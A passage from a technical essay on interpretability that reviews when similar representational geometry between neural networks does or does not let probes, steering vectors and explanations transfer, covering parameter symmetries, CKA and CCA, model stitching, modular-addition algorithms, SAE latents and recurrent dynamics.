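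This offers one explanation of why separately trained networks often have similar geometry, if training favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, also favours such solutions. The theorem does not show that training reaches one, because the analysis covers all solutions regardless of how a network finds them.

Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks among the solutions of a small task. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activations soon stopped working, although the network's function never changed. A probe copied without a transfer map would fail in the same way. They also used regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy depended mainly on the class of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic activations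 predicted others well even when the functions differed, because they retain more information about the input. The small task exaggerates this effect. It had only four training inputs and 16 hidden neurons, so activations that keep the four inputs distinct can fit any target. Still, a high R² between two models is weak evidence that they compute the same function.

### Networks with nonlinear neurons

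Braun and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom by training a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). Its neurons are ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The researchers then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

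An altered network can predict the same digit with different confidence, in which case its function has changed. The paper therefore also tests four changes that preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training images, and measures how well the altered networks recognise noisy test images.

| Change to the network | With noisy inputs | With noisy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a number and divide its outgoing weights by it | no additional harm | accuracy falls faster |
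| Add neurons whose outgoing weights are zero | no additional harm | accuracy falls faster |
| Duplicate neurons and halve their outgoing weights | no additional harm | accuracy falls somewhat faster |
| Change the weights for input directions absent from the training images | accuracy falls faster | no additional harm |

Duplicates do less damage than the other additions because their noise partly averages out. As in the linear case, networks with very different geometries were equally accurate when there was almost no noise. The experiment covers only one small architecture and one easy task, but it makes it unlikely that only linear networks have this freedom.

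*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results about parameter symmetries in networks with one hidden layer. These symmetries are changes to the weights that preserve the output on every possible input. Each one affects the hidden layer through some combination of adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons, or undoing these operations.

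Each entry of the similarity matrix is the inner product of the hidden vectors for two inputs, and a neuron whose activity is v₁ on one input and v₂ on the other adds v₁v₂ to it. Suppose the hidden vectors for two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we add a neuron with an activity of 10 on both inputs and an outgoing weight of zero, the vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine rises from 0 to 100/101 ≈ 0.99. The network's output stays the same, and so does the output of every old probe if we give the probe a weight of zero on the new neuron.

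One can also copy the new neurons from a second network that computes a different function. If their effects on the output cancel, one can scale them up until they dominate the first network's similarity matrix. That matrix then nearly matches the second network's, but the first network still computes its original function. On the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, Theiss and colleagues construct pairs of ReLU networks that compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones.

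Wider networks have more room for such additions, so for ReLUs, the range of similarity scores compatible with one function grows with width until it reaches a limit that is the same for all functions. If the inputs have enough dimensions relative to their number, the correlation with any chosen geometry can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For P inputs, the full range is guaranteed once the network has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the function needs. With 4,096 spare neurons, the guarantee covers up to 91 inputs, but 1,000 inputs would require almost 500,000 spare neurons. The theorem is therefore less informative about networks of realistic width when researchers compare more inputs, although fewer neurons may still allow a good deal of variation.

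Theiss and colleagues use this result to argue against a popular explanation of why trained networks resemble each other, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions and so force networks to converge. If developers use larger networks for harder tasks, the number of possible geometries need not shrink.

### When small weights make the geometry identifiable

A property is identifiable if the available information determines it, here if the function determines the similarity matrix. In nonlinear networks, too, minimising the weights can achieve this. Consider a single ReLU neuron with incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights of length 9. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α preserves the function, and the sum of squared weights is

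α² + 81/α²

The sum of squared lengths is smallest at α = 3, where both lengths are 3 and the sum falls from 82 to 18. In general, the best scaling makes the two lengths equal, and the neuron's weight in the similarity matrix is then proportional to the product of the original lengths. That product also measures how strongly the neuron affects the output. Neurons with no net effect disappear, because they increase the sum without changing the output.

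Theiss and colleagues prove that all the smallest-weight versions of a ReLU network have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width, if two conditions hold. The neurons that the function needs must be able to reproduce it without extra ones, and their contributions must be linearly independent in a specific sense. The ReLU solutions to the XOR task that the paper analyses meet both conditions. So the function alone leaves the geometry of these networks almost unconstrained, but also requiring the weights to be as small as possible fully determines it.

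These theorems concern symmetries within a single hidden layer and don't cover changes that involve several layers. The authors don't claim to have found every set of weights that produces a given function. The theorems also don't directly describe the activations that auditors usually probe in a language model, which are running totals to which every layer adds its output.

### What equal predictions imply for the last layer

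Results for language models exist for the last activation before the prediction. A language model gives the next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation for the text x and g(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an established theorem about two such models with the same number of dimensions D that give every token the same probability after every text. The proof is short. If the probabilities are equal, so are their ratios, and hence for any token y and a fixed reference token y₀

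f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

where the primes mark the second model. Choose D tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and form L′ from the same tokens in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x)

The same matrix relates the two models' final activations on every text. It is invertible if the activations and the unembedding differences both span all D dimensions, a condition called diversity. Under this condition every direction affects the predictions, which rules out the earlier case of a coordinate that one network keeps and another drops. Diversity requires more tokens than dimensions, and language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000.

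Two networks with equal predictions therefore have the same last-layer geometry up to an invertible linear map, as networks A and B do. CCA between their last layers is exactly 1, though CKA can be low. Every probe and steering vector at that layer in one network has an exact counterpart in the other.

Real models never agree exactly, and the theorem fails when agreement is only approximate. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence while their final activations stay far from linearly related. In each model the activations form one cluster per predicted label, but the second model arranges the clusters differently. As the unembedding vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answer. The arrangement of the clusters depends on how the models rank the remaining labels, but that ranking then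 has little effect on the divergence. When the length of the vectors rises from 3 to 18, the divergence falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA never exceeds 0.001.

Trained image classifiers showed a similar but less dramatic effect. Two networks trained on the same ten classes had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but a mean CCA of only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. Their last layers had just two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten clusters. Their predictions were also not close, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the example shows that equally good models can differ in geometry, but it doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions do. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar predictions and more similar activations.

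### A distance that protects probes

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare predictions by their logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before they become probabilities. The logit distance d is the square root of the average squared difference between two models' logits, after centring. Unlike the divergence, it also counts differences between very unlikely tokens. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean CCA, and the paper proves a guarantee for probes as well. If a linear probe recovers a concept's probabilities exactly from the first model's final activations, some linear probe on the second model recovers them with a divergence of at most

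½κ²d²

The constant κ depends on how one builds the probe's weights from the unembedding vectors. It is large when the probe reads a direction that barely affects the logits, so the guarantee is weakest for concepts that have little effect on next-token prediction.

The divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability is ever below some minimum τ, but the limit is far too loose to be useful:

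d² ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ) × divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, and at that value the factor is about 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.01 would then allow a squared logit distance of over 200,000.

The paper tests the consequences in distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's predictions. On images of birds, the teacher's last layer encoded both the species and an attribute such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to minimise the divergence were at least as accurate as the teacher on the species, but linear probes trained on their activations identified the attribute barely more often than chance (about 3%). No linear transfer map could have made the teacher's probe work on the students, because no good linear probe existed for their activations.

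Students trained on an absolute-error version of the logit distance did much better. Their probes came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's, although their mean CCA with the teacher was almost perfect, so a high average correlation can coexist with a considerable loss for one concept. The choice of measure does not fully explain the contrast between the two kinds of student, because the students trained on logits also had a lower divergence from the teacher and therefore imitated it better by either standard. The experiments used image models with ten-dimensional activations, and a language model's many tokens may constrain its last layer more tightly.

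### Earlier layers

Probes and steering vectors usually act on earlier layers, where many further steps separate the activation from the prediction. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the theory to such layers. They consider networks that all reach the best possible loss and whose outputs the training objective determines. The activations of any two of them then match at the earlier layer after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

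ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ

Here c and Δ are constants that don't depend on the model, and 1 + L limits how much the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances. If those layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. If they change distances by up to 1%, the square root is 0.14. If they can double or halve distances, it is 1.73. In network B the second layer shrinks one direction to a tenth, so L is at least 9 and the theorem guarantees very little. It also gives no useful guarantee when later layers discard information, because they then shrink some distances to zero.

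Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the later layers is hard to test, but say that several common training techniques push networks towards it. They also show that independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the values are statistically independent, can remove most of the remaining rotation. Only the order and sign of the directions would then differ between models. This would make features easy to match, but the method finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, and SAEs are based on the assumption that there are many more features than dimensions.

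The architecture can also restrict the geometry. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. If networks A and B did this between their two layers, then for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), B's hidden vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1) would both be rescaled to length 1. B's second layer would return (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), so B would no longer compute the same function as A. B's second layer could still undo a rotation, because rotations preserve length. This fits McCann's finding that small, independently trained transformers differ by essentially a random rotation. That finding may not extend to larger models from different families, where Sadeghi and Becker's test with swapped transfer rules suggests that the difference is more than a rotation.

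## Can two models share a geometry and still need different explanations?

Networks C and D have identical hidden vectors but use different coordinates from them, which shows that similar geometry at one layer doesn't guarantee that a steering vector transfers. This refutes the strict claim of sufficiency, but only narrowly, because the probe still worked and the difference is visible in the second layer. Other counterexamples affect probes and whole interpretations too. Some disappear with a more careful measure of similarity, while others also count against the graded claim that more similarity tends to go with better transfer.

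### A mismatch that the score barely registers

Suppose two models have two-dimensional activations. The first coordinate is the same in both and has a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. The second coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other and to the first. Averaged over many inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY then both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal, while YᵀX has 100 and 0. This gives

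CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000/10,001 ≈ 0.9999

Suppose model A represents refusal on its second coordinate. Model B's activations contain no information about that coordinate, so the best map from B to A predicts the same value of it for every input, and the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Regression also fails to reveal the problem, since A's activations predict 100/101, or 99%, of B's variation. As in the earlier example with noise, SVCCA gives 1 and plain CCA drops to 0.5. But CCA reveals the problem here only because there are so few coordinates. With 99 shared coordinates and one private one, the average correlation would be 0.99.

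Real models also seem to have a shared part and a private part. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) averages the distances between inputs over several models to get a shared component, and treats the rest of each model's distances as its residual. In a transfer test with eight possible answers, the shared component alone reached 70% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The residual reached 41% within its own model but only 9% across models. The failure across models is partly built in, because the residual is by definition what a model doesn't share. The 41% is more informative, because it means the private part contains usable information. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar division in 44 vision and language encoders, between a semantic component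 that aligns linearly and a private component that does not align linearly and is tied to the models' capabilities.

The researcher can avoid the problem by scoring the refusal feature separately. To do this, she measures how much of the variation in A's refusal reading a map from B predicts on new inputs. In the example, the map predicts none of it. The score requires no labels, but for a probe, computing it is almost the same as trying the transfer. It also doesn't cover concepts she hasn't thought to check.

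With a whole-space score such as CKA, the example weakens the graded claim as well as the strict one. If the models shared the second coordinate too, CKA would be exactly 1, so the refusal probe can go from no transfer to perfect transfer while CKA rises only from 0.9999 to 1. If the concepts that auditors care about account for little variance, CKA will barely reflect whether the models share them. The graded claim still holds for scores restricted to the relevant subspace.

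### Twelve months on a circle

The researcher may also have feature directions from both models but be unable to tell from their geometry which feature in B corresponds to which in A. Suppose each model arranges its twelve month features evenly on a circle. She can match A's January to any of the twelve points in B and then go round in either direction, so 24 matchings preserve every distance. All 24 get a perfect score on RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, but only one is correct. If she chooses a matching that is off by three months, A's probe for December becomes a probe for March in B.

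A shuffle test can't identify the right matching, because the 23 wrong ones that also score perfectly would be just as significant. Twelve features have 479,001,600 possible orders, so only about one random matching in 20 million scores perfectly.

The researcher can solve this problem by running the same inputs through both models. If she uses a sentence about 25 December, she can see which feature in B is active when A's December feature is. Two matchings are then still possible, the correct one and its mirror image, which swaps November and January. She can tell which is correct by testing any other month except June, which is opposite December, so both matchings pair it the same way.

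In real models, the representations of the months may also be unevenly spaced, in which case fewer matchings preserve all the distances. But if the arrangement is nearly symmetrical, a wrong matching can still score almost as well as the right one.

The example refutes only the strict claim, and only if "feature geometry" means distances and angles without identifying which feature is which. Lan and colleagues pair features by their activity on shared text before they compare directions, so the example does not affect the graded claim as long as the pairing is sound. But the pairing uses evidence about what the features respond to, which the geometry alone does not provide.

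Researchers can also pair features by name. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) does this for 21 emotions in five models and finds that the pattern of cosines between the emotions is highly correlated across the models. The paper treats this as a reasonable basis for trying to transfer techniques, but not as a substitute for a learned transfer map.

### The clock and the pizza

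Two networks might also represent their inputs in the same way and then process them differently. The best-known candidate comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, some with standard attention and others with constant attention, which weights all tokens equally. Both kinds usually learned to place the numbers on circles, with the number a at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. Each network used several circles with different values of k.

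The paper describes two algorithms that start from such a circle. With twelve hours and k = 1, the "clock" algorithm adds 10 and 3 as follows:

1. It places 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is 390°, which is the same as 30°.
3. It compares this angle with that of every possible answer. The best match is 1, at 30°.

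The "pizza" algorithm does not need to multiply the inputs:

1. It places 10 and 3 on the circle in the same way.
2. It averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre and an angle of 15°.
3. It doubles the angle to get 30° and chooses 1.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices. The network doubles the angle using absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

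The two algorithms give the same answers but with different confidence. Their scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This distance is 0.97 for 6 + 7, which also makes 1, so the pizza algorithm's score for the right answer is almost four times as high as for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the points lie opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre and the algorithm has no angle to double. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors, and the network needs several circles to correct them. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a network with constant attention to certain circles, its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. A network with standard attention reached 100% with three.

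They concluded that the network with constant attention used the pizza algorithm, because the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores on each isolated circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The correct answer's score also depended strongly on a − b in that network, but not in the one with standard attention.

If this is right, a probe for the first number could transfer between two such networks that use the same circles, but the interpretation could not. Someone who applied the clock account to a pizza network would wrongly expect equal confidence for all pairs and would not know where to look for errors. Similar embeddings would then not be sufficient to transfer an account of the algorithm. But a researcher who also compared the layer one step later would see a difference, because the two accounts predict that the clock's points lie on a circle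 there and the pizza's fill a disc.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both implement one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, so if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The networks use a looser version, in which each neuron is active for a group of candidate answers that are neighbours on its circle, and combining several circles leaves one candidate. The number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

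Whether an interpretation transfers may therefore depend on how detailed it is. The description "the network combines several approximate remainders" would hold for both kinds of network, but the more detailed "the network multiplies coordinates" might hold for only one. An auditor who wants to predict errors may need the more detailed description.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that networks don't learn clocks in practice. In a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, they examined the pre-ReLU activations of the first-layer neurons belonging to one circle. In both networks these activations formed the pizza's disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

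They also offer an explanation. For a pair of inputs at angles θ_a and θ_b, such a neuron computes approximately

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

They prove, under mild conditions, that the neurons form a disc if φ and φ′ are equal in each neuron, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions if they are independent. Neither shape is a clock. In a comparison of 703 trained networks, the angles φ and φ′ followed almost the same distribution with standard attention as with constant attention. Networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side formed a torus instead, and the disc is a linear projection of that torus.

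On this account, clocks and pizzas share both a geometry and an algorithm, so they are consistent with the claim of sufficiency. They aren't independent evidence for it, though, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer the common algorithm largely from the common geometry. The shape of the first layer also doesn't explain why the scores of the two published networks depend so differently on a − b. Whichever account is right, a single arithmetic task is weak evidence for or against the graded claim.

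In language models, too, similarity at one stage of processing doesn't guarantee similarity at the next. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.875 between models before they reach an answer and 0.274 afterwards, with the change concentrated in a few layers. The paper predicts that explanations of early processing, such as factual recall, will transfer between architectures, but that explanations of late reasoning will not. This prediction is based on CKA rather than a transfer test.

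### Compatible models that use different evidence

Chen and colleagues fitted their stitching maps to reproduce the second model's activations. Researchers who compare image classifiers often train the map for accuracy on labelled images instead. If the stitched model is at least as accurate as the receiver (the model that supplies the later layers), they call the receiver compatible with the sender (the model that supplies the early layers). Many have taken compatibility to mean that the two models capture similar information.

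Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that two models can be compatible even when they rely on different information. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour per digit, so a classifier could identify the digit from either its shape or the colour. They trained one classifier on plain patches of colour and another on digits with random colours. The colour classifier was compatible with the digit classifier, and the combination was more accurate than the digit classifier alone.

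Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour classifier, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images. They stitched the colour classifier into one trained on grey digits and used only plain patches to train and test the map. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task. They then replaced the sender with random noise arranged in ten clusters, one per class, which was also compatible. With a receiver trained on ImageNet, clustered noise reached 100% at the last three of six stitching points, compared with the receiver's own accuracy of 76% on ImageNet's photographs.

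Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds largely because the activations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten targets, provided that the centres are linearly independent. Accuracy fell as they added noise around each centre, which supports this explanation. They could also stitch a model to itself, especially at later layers, with the labels shifted by one so that images of a 7 counted as an 8. Ten clusters that are all the same distance from one another can be matched in 3,628,800 ways that preserve distances, compared with 24 for the months. Not every pair of models is compatible, though. A model trained on images with altered textures reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into the ImageNet model.

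These experiments concern stitching, and Smith and colleagues deliberately leave out measures such as CKA, but the same problem can affect those measures. Suppose that the colour classifier and the digit classifier each reduce every class to a single point, and that the ten points are equally far apart. On images where colour and digit always go together, the distances between inputs are then the same in both models up to scale, so CKA and RSA are 1. This happens even though the inputs are paired correctly. Yet the models need different explanations, because the colour classifier uses the background and the digit classifier uses the shape. Smith and colleagues cite 2022 work by Dujmović and colleagues that used artificial datasets to make a similar argument about RSA.

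The auditor could run into this problem with refusals. Suppose model A refuses when a request describes a burglary, while model B refuses when the prompt contains the word "illegal". If all her test prompts have both features or neither, the two models' activations may look alike and A's probe may work perfectly in B. But the probe would then miss burglary requests in B that don't contain the word.

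This refutes the strict claim and also weakens the graded one, because high similarity on inputs where two cues coincide does not predict transfer to inputs where they differ. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a stitched model from kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA. This bound supports the graded claim if transfer means accuracy after stitching, but Smith and colleagues' results show that a stitched model can be accurate even when the two models share no information about the input.

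A researcher who suspects a particular cue can test for it by varying colour and shape separately, so that the two classifiers' clusters no longer match. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing the cue. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activation in the sender as the original image. They then train the map on these artificial images, using the receiver's outputs for them as targets. If both models rely on the same evidence, the receiver should also respond similarly to an artificial image and its original. If they don't, the receiver's outputs for the artificial images bear little relation to the originals, and the map trained on those outputs fails on real images.

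In one test, the sender had learned from images in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary images. Under standard stitching, the two networks scored as highly similar in the deep layers. With the artificial images, their similarity quickly fell to chance. Similarity fell much less between two networks that differed only in their random starting point.

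This is a good reply to Smith and colleagues, though so far it covers only image classifiers. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for how similar two networks really are. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because researchers can't gradually adjust text, which is made of separate tokens. For the graded claim, this work suggests that similarity is much better evidence when researchers choose inputs that could expose a difference.

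### What a feature detects and what it does

A feature that clearly responds to the same thing in two models may still affect them differently. Earlier studies found that SAE latents with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects on a model's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examined how consistent these effects are in Gemma-2-2B. They took up to 64 contexts in which a latent was active, removed the latent from the SAE's reconstruction after layer 12, and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a latent always changes the activation along the latent's decoder direction, and they tested whether the logits also change in a consistent direction.

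Across three types of SAE, 10,632 latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of them had effects that pointed in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined or nearly confined to a few dimensions. The researchers also selected 239 latents that were active in nearly all examples of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. Only three of these had effects in a single direction, while 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the categories.

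The latents still affected the model's performance. Removing nine of them from one SAE reduced accuracy on a word-list labelling task from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. We would also expect a latent that helps with copying to have varied effects, since copying "apple" and copying "car" should raise different logits. "This latent supports copying" may therefore be a correct explanation even though no fixed direction describes the latent's effect on the output. The counts depend on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and many latents remained unclassified.

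The study covers a single model, so it doesn't test transfer. But it does show that a latent's decoder direction is a poor guide to its effect, which also depends on the later layers and the prompt. If the effect of one direction varies this much within a model, similarity between two models' directions is unlikely to predict the effect of steering very well. This counts against the graded claim for steering, though only indirectly. To test the claim directly, one could remove matched latents from two models with the same tokenizer and correlate the changes in their logits. Both models would need the same prompts, or a difference between prompts could look like a failed transfer.

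Usama and Chang, cited in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), compared models and found that the information models share can be decoded from each of them but has little causal influence on their predictions. *Convergence Without Understanding* likewise describes shared features that have no causal role, and causal components that models don't share. In its models with standard multi-head attention, the most influential single head could flip 43% to 63% of answers, compared with 20% in models with grouped-query attention, an increasingly common alternative. A probe for a shared feature without a causal role could transfer perfectly without helping an auditor explain why either model refuses.

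## Can an explanation transfer when the geometry differs?

If similar geometry were necessary for transfer, an auditor who found a low similarity score between two models could conclude, without further tests, that an explanation of one would not transfer to the other. The stretched linear networks already show that similarity is not necessary under measures such as CKA. One could object that "similar" should mean similar up to a linear map, which is roughly what CCA and SVCCA measure. A stronger counterexample would be an explanation that transfers even though no linear map fits well.

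### The same dynamics in different shapes

Recurrent networks come close to providing one. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a state h, a list of numbers that it updates from the previous state and the new input x:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 recurrent networks for each of three tasks. They combined four architectures with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points. In one task, the network receives three signals that are mostly 0 but occasionally 1 or −1, and must continuously output the last nonzero value of each.

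To explain how a network does this, the researchers looked for its fixed points, which are states that stay almost unchanged when no new signal arrives. A fixed point is stable if the state returns to it after a small push. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three values, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them direct the state towards the right corner after a new signal. The network stores the three values by keeping its state at the corresponding corner.

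The researchers then compared the networks' states using SVCCA, and the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. CKA gave similar clusters. They also drew a graph for each network, with the fixed points as nodes and arrows showing how often a state that started close to one fixed point ended up at another. These graphs were very similar for all architectures.

Two networks can have the same fixed points but different geometry. Suppose a network stores a value as a single number h, which settles at 1 if it is positive and at −1 if it is negative, with an unstable fixed point at 0. A second network uses g = h³ instead. Its fixed points are also −1, 0 and 1, and its state moves between them in the same way, so the explanation of the first network also holds for the second. But no linear map turns h into h³. If h is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between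 the two states is 0.92. With h⁹ it is 0.69, and higher odd powers bring it arbitrarily close to 0. No minimum linear similarity score is therefore strictly necessary for an explanation of the algorithm to transfer.

The trained networks are weaker evidence than this example. Clusters show that geometry varies systematically with architecture, but not that it varies a lot. Comparing the graphs also requires networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded those with an unusual number. The excluded networks were under 10% of the total, but they are the ones most likely to work differently.

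As with the clock and the pizza, how much of the explanation transfers depends on its level of detail. In another task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. In all architectures, the fixed points lay approximately along a line, and the position on this line held the running total. The simplest architecture added along a single direction, while the more complex ones spread the addition over many. The explanation that position on a line holds the total therefore transfers between architectures, but adding the detail that the network sums along one direction limits it to the simplest architecture.

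The same task is also evidence against the graded claim. The researchers compared trained and untrained networks of the simplest architecture on the task's inputs. In their example, a trained tanh network had a higher SVCCA score with two untrained networks than with a trained ReLU network. An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so an explanation of the trained one can't hold for it. Someone who used the score to decide where to apply the explanation would have wrongly chosen an untrained network over the trained ReLU network.

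Geometry is still relevant. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) cites the recurrent networks as a reason to doubt that geometry and function are related, but also explains why they should be. Whatever a linear probe can read from a layer is readily available to the next layer. The usual similarity measures ignore shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, which also leave a linear probe's accuracy largely unaffected. This argument covers the information in a layer, but not how the network processes it over time, which the fixed points describe.

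### Features matched by when they are active

Language models with different architectures also seem to share many features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared Pythia-160m, a transformer, with Mamba-130m, which has no attention heads and carries information between tokens in a running state, somewhat like a recurrent network. Both models have 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset.

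The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through each model. For every Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent, in any layer, whose activity correlated most strongly with it. Since even the best of almost 590,000 candidates may be a poor match, they ran the same search on three other sets of SAEs for comparison.

| Where they searched for a match | Average best correlation |
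|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs with the same size and sparsity | below 0.2 |

More than 55% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. The average correlation was only 0.044 lower between the two architectures than between models that differed just in random seed. Even retraining the SAEs on the same model gave an average 0.194 below a perfect 1. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.044, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offers twice as many candidate matches.

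The best matches are mostly simple features, such as one that activates on a single word or punctuation mark. Features with a broader theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture. An auditor would have the same difficulty with refusal, which is a broad theme.

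They also compared the circuit for induction. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a language model tends to predict "Lovelace". In a transformer, one attention head stores at the "Lovelace" position that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, a second head finds that position and copies "Lovelace".

Wang and colleagues looked for the corresponding parts of Mamba by replacing activations along one route at a time with activations from an altered text and measuring how much the correct answer's score fell. The most important state was in layer 17 of 24. There, a component that mixes a few neighbouring tokens combines "Ada" with "Lovelace" and writes the pair into the running state, and the model retrieves it at the second "Ada". The general explanation, that the model stores a pair and looks it up by its first member, therefore holds for both models.

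The one difference is that Mamba writes the pair into its state one position late, at the token after "Lovelace", and the researchers don't know why. Someone who followed the transformer account literally would edit the state at "Lovelace" and miss the stored pair. The researchers also compared the two circuits only qualitatively, without measuring how similar they are.

Wang and colleagues did not measure the geometry, so these results don't show that an explanation can transfer without similar geometry. They did not compare the angles between matched features or fit a map between the two models' activations. The models share a tokenizer and training data, so their geometry may well be similar. One could check this by computing SVCCA on the decoder directions of the matched features, as Lan and colleagues did for other models.

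Matching activity is no substitute for this test. Suppose two models each have three features in two dimensions, and only one feature is active at a time, with varying strength. In model A the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Model B has the same first two directions, but its third is (0.6, −0.8), so the cosine between the second and third features is 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B. An SAE that keeps only the strongest latent can identify the active feature in both models, so the matched latents have a correlation of 1. But a linear map that leaves the first two directions unchanged also leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, so it can't produce B's third direction.

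If the third feature represents refusal in both models, its label transfers perfectly. Encoding A's activations with A's SAE and decoding them with B's directions converts them into B's activations, but this map is not linear. The example depends on having more features than dimensions, because if the three directions were linearly independent, some linear map would take them to any three directions in B.

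### Two dictionaries for one model

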